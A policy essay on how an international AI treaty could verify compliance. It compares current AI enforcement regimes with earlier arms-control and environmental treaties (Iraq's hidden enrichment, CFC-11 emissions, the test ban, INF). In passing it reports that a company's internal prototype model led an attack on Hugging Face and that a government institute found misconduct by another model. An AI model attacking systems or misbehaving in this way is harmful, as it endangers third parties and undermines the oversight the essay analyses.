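The EU has the strongest formal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk, and their developers must evaluate them and report serious incidents. This threshold is another case of trigger dependence, although the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use its powers.

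New York's RAISE Act sets a clearer deadline. Large developers will have to report a safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If a rule like this had covered the Medicare breach, it could have cut OpenAI's 29-day wait to about three days, but it would not have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI knew. The report would also have gone to New York, and officials there would still have had to tell the Australian government.

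Deterrence also depends on the size of the fine, as the threshold from the simple inspection game, G / (G + L), shows. Suppose a company could gain $10 million by skipping a test. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the fine alone would deter the company only if the chance of detection were above 91 percent. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, which would lower the threshold to 1.6 percent. Real fines may fall far short of the maximum, and a scandal can cost more than either fine. Still, the weaker law adds little deterrence for a company subject to both.

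China's binding AI rules affect companies within their scope. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable some humanlike AI agents before new rules on such services took effect in July 2026. But China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 2023, apply to services for the public and exempt research and internal use. Its framework for broader dangers, such as loss of control over AI, is only guidance.

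The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in laws whose obligations begin when a model is publicly released, and the imagined agreement has the same gap. The model that led the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

Much of the official response to the 2026 incidents came from authorities that did not wait for a specialized AI regulator. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Australia set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offense. All of these authorities acted after someone had made the incident public or told them about it, so they helped with enforcement but not detection.

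### What happens to voluntary promises

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, and promised to have internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is legally unenforceable. An auditor could still find problems, but a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking any law.

Earlier promises of this kind have a mixed record. At a White House meeting in 2023, Google pledged to publish safety reports for major model releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company later released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without one.

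In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its own safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This is one company's decision, but the same reasoning applies to any laboratory in a close race, so competition can weaken several companies' promises at the same time. Adding more signatories would not make those promises independent.

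Voluntary restraint has had some value. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts. Halting development while a rival continued would be a much greater sacrifice, and a treaty would have to secure restraint of that kind. A binding treaty might make pausing easier, since a company would know that its competitors had to pause too, provided that their governments enforced the rule.

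### Whether one weak enforcer undoes the rest

One argument is that weak enforcement in country B undermines strict enforcement in country A. If B neglects enforcement, a developer can move its riskiest work there, and a dangerous model trained in B can cause harm anywhere. A's strict regulators would then constrain only the companies that stayed. This argument applies the minimum rule to countries. Smugglers of AI chips similarly looked for the countries with the loosest controls.

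But a developer cannot always choose a single regulator. The EU's rules apply to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. Suppose B's regulator has a 10 percent chance of exposing a violation, a foreign regulator 30 percent, and outside victims and testers together 25 percent. If these chances are independent, the combined chance is 53 percent. If B's regulator stopped work altogether, the combined chance would fall only to about 48 percent. For a company with foreign customers, overlapping regulators provide separate checks, and losing the weakest one lowers the chance of exposure the least.

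The 2026 incidents give this reply some support. The National (2026) reported that in July it was unclear whether OpenAI had told the US government about the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had already gone to the police. A British government institute reported misconduct by an American company's model. Australia had no say over how OpenAI trained its models, but it could still put considerable pressure on the company. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that an Australian Senate inquiry asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify. Kwon traveled from the United States to answer questions before a separate parliamentary committee, and both companies told that committee they would welcome mandatory incident reporting.

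Lack of independence is again the weak point. Several regulators may learn of a breach from the same company report, and if the company leaves something out, they all miss it. Victims can also have reasons to stay quiet. While Australia was investigating, the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. He may have had good grounds, but a third country relying on public reports would have learned nothing in the meantime.

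### A project with no customers

A secret project backed by B's government would escape most of this. It would sell nothing abroad, so foreign regulators would have no leverage over it. It would not hire Irregular or invite the UK AI Security Institute to test its models. B's regulator would answer to the government backing the project. Even in an open legal system, the rules may not cover such work. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. In the example, the 53 percent would fall to zero.

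Outside victims would be the exception, but only once B used the model against somebody. They could strengthen the ban on attacking hospitals and power grids, where the other checks are weak, but would add almost nothing to the compute cap, because a training run has no victim. If B kept the model in reserve or used it quietly for intelligence work, A would still depend on chip accounts, spies and whistleblowers to find it. A careless operation might reveal the project, as the scale of the attack on Hugging Face did, but by then the model would already exist, and A would have to prove whose it was.

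## The record of earlier treaties with several checks

The incidents of 2026 involved companies that cooperated with investigators. Earlier treaties offer evidence about states, including some that lied to inspectors and some that bargained for years over what inspectors could see. None of them concerned AI, so each is only a partial analogy.

### Iraq's two uranium supplies

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons, including Iraq, to accept IAEA checks on all their nuclear material. Inspectors could check whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning that all the declared material was still there, or complete, meaning that the state had declared all its material. The safeguards agreement covered both questions, but the IAEA spent almost all its effort on correctness, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model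 Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010).

Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at Tuwaitha, a research center near Baghdad. Inspectors normally went only to agreed points inside those facilities. In other buildings on the site, Iraq secretly separated plutonium and tested electromagnetic isotope separation, which enriches uranium with large magnets. It was also building or running bigger plants elsewhere, including two for this kind of enrichment and one for developing the weapon itself.

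Iraq declared the large quantities of uranium concentrate it imported from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse them. It also produced more than 100 tons of its own and sent it to a secret conversion plant. The rules did not require Iraq to report the location or scale of this production, because the concentrate was not yet pure enough for that requirement to apply. Inspectors could therefore have tracked all the concentrate from Niger without learning anything about the weapons program.

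The rules had several other gaps. A state had to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so Iraq could lawfully come close to finishing a plant without reporting it. States did not have to declare factories that made enrichment equipment if the factories held no nuclear material, and foreign suppliers did not have to report the equipment they sold to Iraq.

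Inspectors discovered the program only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave them much wider rights. Foreign intelligence agencies told them where to look. Iraqi officials removed equipment from one site against the chief inspector's orders, but the team had photographs. By the end of its second inspection, the team had concluded that Iraq was secretly enriching uranium, as the IAEA reported that year. According to a former inspector's history on exportcontrols.info, Iraq had expected to produce large amounts of weapon-usable uranium by the mid-1990s.

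Iraq is the clearest historical case of false confidence, although not everyone was fooled. According to the IAEA's own account, the press had speculated about secret work for years, but nobody had given the agency hard information. At least one government suspected one of the enrichment plants, and several were already blocking Iraq's purchases for a separate centrifuge program. The IAEA and the exporting governments each relied on a check that the other was not making. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the IAEA had tacitly relied on intelligence services to find any hidden work and report where it was. Exporting governments presumed that Iraq would use their equipment only where inspectors could see it.

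The checks on declared material still had some value. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq began a crash program to extract weapon-usable uranium from its reactor fuel, which the IAEA was monitoring. An IAEA document calls this a "blatant and readily detectable violation". Iraq planned to have the uranium in metal form by April 1991, so inspectors might still have found out too late, but air raids stopped the work in January. Iraq had spent years on slower and more expensive routes before it touched that fuel. This fits the idea that inspections had deterred it, though Iraq may also have wanted a larger supply than the fuel could provide.

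Nearly all the checks in Iraq's agreement with the IAEA served one obligation, so the agreement was not layered in the sense used for AI. The case is therefore evidence about coverage. More visits to the declared reactors would have produced more clean reports without revealing the magnets a few buildings away.

### How the Additional Protocol covered the missing route

The IAEA and its members spent six years working out a remedy. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign in addition to its existing agreement. It added checks on most of the routes Iraq had used, although states worried about the cost to their industries won some limits on those checks.

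| Gap that Iraq used | Remedy | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared buildings at a declared site | Access to every building on the site | Little |
| Undeclared sites elsewhere | Access when a question or inconsistency arises, and environmental samples | Inspectors need a reason to look in a particular place |
| Ore and other material outside the old checks | Information and access from mines to waste | Little |
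| Factories that make enrichment equipment | Reports on the manufacture of listed items | Items with other industrial uses, and equipment for building the weapon |
| Imported equipment | Reports by exporting states | Routine reports by importers, and systematic verification |
| Late notice of new facilities | Earlier design information, under a separate change in 1992 | A state can still conceal the facility |

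The new tools had already proved useful in North Korea, under the old type of agreement. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analyzed the particles they collected, which suggested that there had been several operations. The United States then supplied satellite images of two undeclared structures that seemed to hold radioactive waste. The two checks worked in different ways, and together they exposed a false declaration that one check alone might have missed.

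But when the IAEA demanded access to the structures, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty, and neither the agency nor the Security Council succeeded in making it comply. Rosenthal and colleagues also note that the suspicious activity was at or next to declared facilities, which made it easier to expose. The case shows much less about how inspectors would find a remote site.

The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that 152 states had signed it by December 2021 and 138 had put it into effect. A government that planned to use a hidden site could refuse the agreement that would help inspectors find it. Its refusal might raise suspicion, but governments also refuse because of cost, secrecy or pride.

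The measures on manufacturing and exports carry over best to the treaty between A and B. Reports from the few factories that make AI chips could reveal a purchase that B left out of its declaration. Wipe samples do not carry over, because enriching uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, while a training run in a warehouse leaves nothing similar on the walls.

### The gas that contradicted the reports

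The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments report their own production each year, and no international inspectors visit their factories. One of the main chemicals is CFC-11, which manufacturers used in insulating foam. Its reported production was close to zero from 2006 onward, and a worldwide production ban took full effect in 2010.

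Scientists could check total CFC-11 emissions without relying on any government. The gas stays in the air for about half a century, so they can estimate new emissions from how quickly its concentration falls. Rigby explains in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions* that the fall slowed after 2013, which surprised the researchers because emissions should have kept declining.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, estimated that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, give or take 5,000, an increase of about a quarter. Changes in the upper atmosphere may explain part of this, so the true increase could have been as little as half the estimate. Montzka and colleagues found that continuing releases of CFC-11 from old foam and refrigerators could not explain the change, and concluded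 that somebody was probably making the chemical without reporting it.

Atmospheric measurements could show that a violation existed but not who was responsible. In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used data from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not trace the source of the rest, partly because few stations are near enough to other industrial regions.

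Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement after the first findings, and the emissions fell quickly. Between 2018 and 2019, the world total dropped by 18,000 tonnes to about 52,000, close to the 2008–2012 average. This is the best example of an independent check correcting a weak one, because the measurements did not rely on the national reports and a false report could not distort them.

Even so, the check took about five years to produce a public finding. At 13,000 tonnes a year, that meant about 65,000 tonnes of extra emissions. EFCTC, a trade body for European fluorocarbon producers, argued that emissions at this level would not significantly affect the ozone layer's recovery. But much of the new CFC-11 had gone into products that had not yet released it. By the start of 2020, the amount held in such products had grown by between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes.

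The method also works only for large violations. A factory making 1,000 tonnes a year would have been too small to detect, given the uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes. Detection would be even harder under an AI treaty, because a secret training run releases no gas that spreads around the world. Chip production records are the nearest substitute, and they depend on manufacturers telling the truth. The delay would also matter more, because 10,000 H100s could complete six training runs at the imagined agreement's cap in five years.

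### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Their main difficulty was that the checks worked much better in the air than underground. At a conference in 1958, experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton, but only 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Some small underground tests looked like earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites.

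The three powers stopped testing while they talked. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), this informal moratorium held for almost three years despite doubts about verification and pressure at home to resume. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961.

The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year, enough to sample 20 percent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By late 1962 it was asking for eight to ten. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then offered two or three, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already suggested two to four. Dean denied this. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that he had held the conversations informally and without an interpreter. In April 1963, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the difference between his three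 inspections and their seven "should not be impossible to resolve", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963).

By a rough estimate, the four extra inspections would have roughly doubled the chance of visiting the site of a secret test. If 20 inspections covered 20 percent of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 a year. If ten of these were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, three inspections would have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 53 percent chance. With only one secret test, the chances would be 3 and 7 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but they might also have visited the right place and found nothing.

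So the difference could matter to a state planning a series of tests but hardly mattered to one planning a single explosion. Neither government seems to have chosen its number by this kind of calculation. Daley, in War on the Rocks, describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each side should accept. According to Burr and Montford, Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five if the two sides could agree on how the inspections would work.

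They could not agree on that either. The Soviet Union wanted to fix the number of inspections first and the procedures later, while the West wanted the procedures first. Each feared giving something away before seeing the whole treaty. Khrushchev also disliked having any foreign inspectors. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", an example of the trade-off between assurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

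On July 15, 1963, Khrushchev withdrew the offer of two or three inspections, the American envoy Averell Harriman reported in a telegram quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The negotiators turned to a narrower treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and underwater, and finished the text within two weeks. Each side could monitor such tests without inspections on the other's territory.

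The three governments were able to agree on the treaty because they dropped the ban on underground tests, which would have been the hardest obligation to check. The treaty stopped their tests in the air and the resulting radioactive fallout, but testing moved underground and became routine there.

This supports, with reservations, the worry that an extra obligation can delay a treaty. The American military opposed a complete ban for reasons unrelated to the number of inspections, and Khrushchev's motives in 1963 included isolating China. Leaving out underground tests also worked because fallout was itself a serious harm. If A and B signed only a compute cap and left out evaluations and uses, the value of their treaty would depend on whether large training runs were dangerous enough by themselves to be worth stopping.

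### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, went on to violate it with a very large secret program. In 1995, the members began negotiating a protocol that would add checks.

By the spring of 2001, the chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It combined several things:

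- declarations of facilities such as biodefense laboratories, vaccine plants and laboratories for the most dangerous germs
- visits to randomly chosen declared facilities
- a procedure for clarifying doubtful declarations
- investigations of suspected attacks and suspicious facilities
- provisions on trade and scientific cooperation
- a new international organization to run all of this

The United States rejected the draft that July. Its delegation argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would do little to deter a cheater, yet would put biodefense work and commercial secrets at risk. This was in effect the weakest-layer argument, that a country could keep its weapons work out of the declared facilities while honest countries and their drug companies submitted to inspection. The negotiations ended without an agreed text, and in December the United States proposed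 closing the negotiating group.

The number of subjects in the draft made bargaining harder. Some developing countries wanted looser export controls in return for accepting inspections, and Western governments refused. This dispute over trade made it harder to agree on obligations for laboratories.

However, complexity was probably not the main cause. The American delegation said that further redrafting would not make the text acceptable, so a shorter version of the same approach would presumably have failed too. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, is also long and combines declarations, routine inspections and inspections on demand, yet it entered into force with American participation.

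A better explanation is that biological weapons are hard to separate from ordinary industry, a problem for which Daley's article in War on the Rocks cites work by Vaynman and Volpe. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the building that houses it may contain valuable secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley adds that disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefense and export controls also helped to defeat the protocol, so the technology made the politics harder but did not decide the outcome.

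Large AI data centers, like the fermenter, can be used for both lawful and forbidden work, but they are much easier to see. A compute cap would probably be easier to negotiate than checks on how laboratories and armed forces use small models. The comparison with biology is closest for those checks.

### Intrusive checks between rivals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the main counterexample to the claim that rivals will not accept many checks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two thirds of them Soviet.

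The treaty combined several kinds of check:

| Check | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| Exchange of data on missiles, launchers and bases | Anything found later that did not match the declaration |
| Inspectors present at the destruction of missiles | Missiles that one side claimed to have destroyed but kept |
| Short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and later 10 | Banned missiles at declared or former bases |
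| Resident inspectors outside one missile plant in each country | New missiles leaving the plant |
| Satellites, with a promise not to interfere with them | Test flights, and launchers at undeclared sites |

These checks reinforced each other. Once B has told A how many missiles it owns and where they are, a satellite photograph of a launcher in the wrong place is evidence of a violation. B could try to hide missiles indoors, but its army could not train with them or test them without some risk that A would notice.

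The simplicity of the obligation helped. The United States had wanted the right to inspect suspicious sites almost anywhere, but gave up that demand in 1987, after the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate the missiles worldwide instead of keeping a small number. Under a complete ban, inspectors did not need to count permitted missiles, because finding a single missile would show a violation. American officials had also begun to worry about Soviet inspectors visiting sensitive American sites. The stricter obligation therefore allowed less intrusive checks, the opposite of what one might expect from the bargaining worry.

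The treaty still had gaps. In 1990, East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, one of the banned types. The Soviet Union had supplied them before the treaty was signed and had not mentioned them during the negotiations. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. Since the missiles no longer belonged to the Soviet Union, neither its declaration nor the inspections covered them.

A more serious problem came after inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and later said the tests had begun in the late 2000s. According to American intelligence officials, Russia first flew the missile a long way from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test could look lawful, but together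 they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Longer inspections might not have prevented this, because the resident inspectors in Russia had watched a plant that made ballistic missiles, and a different company built the cruise missile. The case does show how a treaty's coverage can become outdated. In an AI agreement, two training runs, each below the cap, could similarly add up to something that neither would have been alone.

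The INF Treaty is evidence that rivals can accept many checks on one obligation. It is weaker evidence about an agreement with three obligations, and the missiles were unusually well suited to arms control. They had no civilian use, and nobody could copy one over a network. Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have brought little advantage. In the terms of the inspection game, the gain from cheating was small enough for moderate checks to deter it, whereas a secret AI model might be worth far more.

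Politics mattered at least as much as the design of the checks. In 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on the same missiles. Four years later, under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet government accepted inspections that earlier leaders had treated as spying.

### When more guards mean less security

None of these cases shows whether checks can weaken each other. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that they can, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks. He described three ways extra protection can backfire.

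Sagan's first concern is shared failure, in which a fault in one part brings down the whole system. A second aircraft engine helps if the first stops, but each added engine is another that could catch fire and bring down the plane. Likewise, each additional guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. The second concern is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect somebody else to act. The third is overcompensation, in which people who feel better protected take greater risks.

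His evidence consists of examples and psychological research, including experiments in which bystanders were slower to help when others were present. It does not include measurements of how security at a nuclear site changes as the number of guards grows. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect each other but showed how much Sagan's conclusion depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each new colleague takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn replaced the subtraction with a proportional loss. The multiplication formula then gives these results for the whole force:

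| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard slightly weakens security and a sixth leaves the site defenseless. If each guard loses only 5 percent, adding guards keeps helping until there is almost nothing left to gain. Bunn acknowledged that he had no data to show which assumption was right.

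He also pointed out that more guards can make each one more effective. Guards who expect to lose may run away, while a larger force may stay and fight. With enough people, a site can require two of them to be present for any critical task, which makes it harder for one traitor to do damage. He recommended using mock attacks to collect real data.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* reports two other replies to Sagan. Yellman thought Sagan had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy, while Carroll thought redundancy's most important effect was to make people feel safe. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Infiltrators could make security fall as the force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to a shared failure. Because the simulation was built from Sagan's hypotheses,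 it can show that they are coherent but not how often the mechanisms operate in practice.

In a transcript of CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan later said that his exchange with Bunn had been fairly theoretical and had made them both realize how little good empirical work existed on insider threats. The two then collected cases together. Their *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. This confirms that guards can be a threat, but not that hiring more of them increases theft.

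Shirking seems the most relevant of the three mechanisms to treaties, because Iraq is close to an example. The IAEA left the search for hidden sites to intelligence services, and exporters left oversight of their equipment to the IAEA, though nobody had decided to neglect the problem. In an AI agreement, the team that reads power meters might assume that the evaluators would catch a dangerous model, while the evaluators assumed that the meters would reveal an undeclared run. Negotiators could reduce this risk by naming one body responsible for each route, including the search for hidden clusters. They could also test the arrangement with staged violations, much as Bunn suggested for guards.

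### What five cases can establish

Each of these five cases illustrates part of the dispute, but they cannot show how often layered checks succeed. Historians and negotiators remember them because something went visibly wrong or surprisingly right, so they are not a random sample.

The record of violations is also incomplete, and archival work cannot fully correct it. Iraq's program was discovered because Iraq lost a war, and the CFC-11 emissions were discovered because the gas lingers in the air. A state that cheated without being caught and then stopped may be recorded as having complied. Counting only known violations would therefore make past checks look more effective than they were.

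Earlier treaties also differed in several ways at once, which makes the effect of their checks hard to isolate. The INF Treaty had more on-site checks than the 1963 test ban, but it also involved a different Soviet leader and a different weapon, and satellites had improved by then. Nobody can rerun the 1963 talks with a proposal for five inspections, or the biological weapons negotiations without the trade clauses, to see whether the outcome would change.

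A single case can still disprove a claim that something never happens. Iraq shows that a long run of accurate inspections can miss a large violation, and INF shows that rivals sometimes accept intrusive checks. A larger sample of treaties would help most with questions about bargaining, since failed negotiations leave drafts, telegrams and memoirs. It would help less with questions about detection, because the most relevant violations are the ones nobody found.
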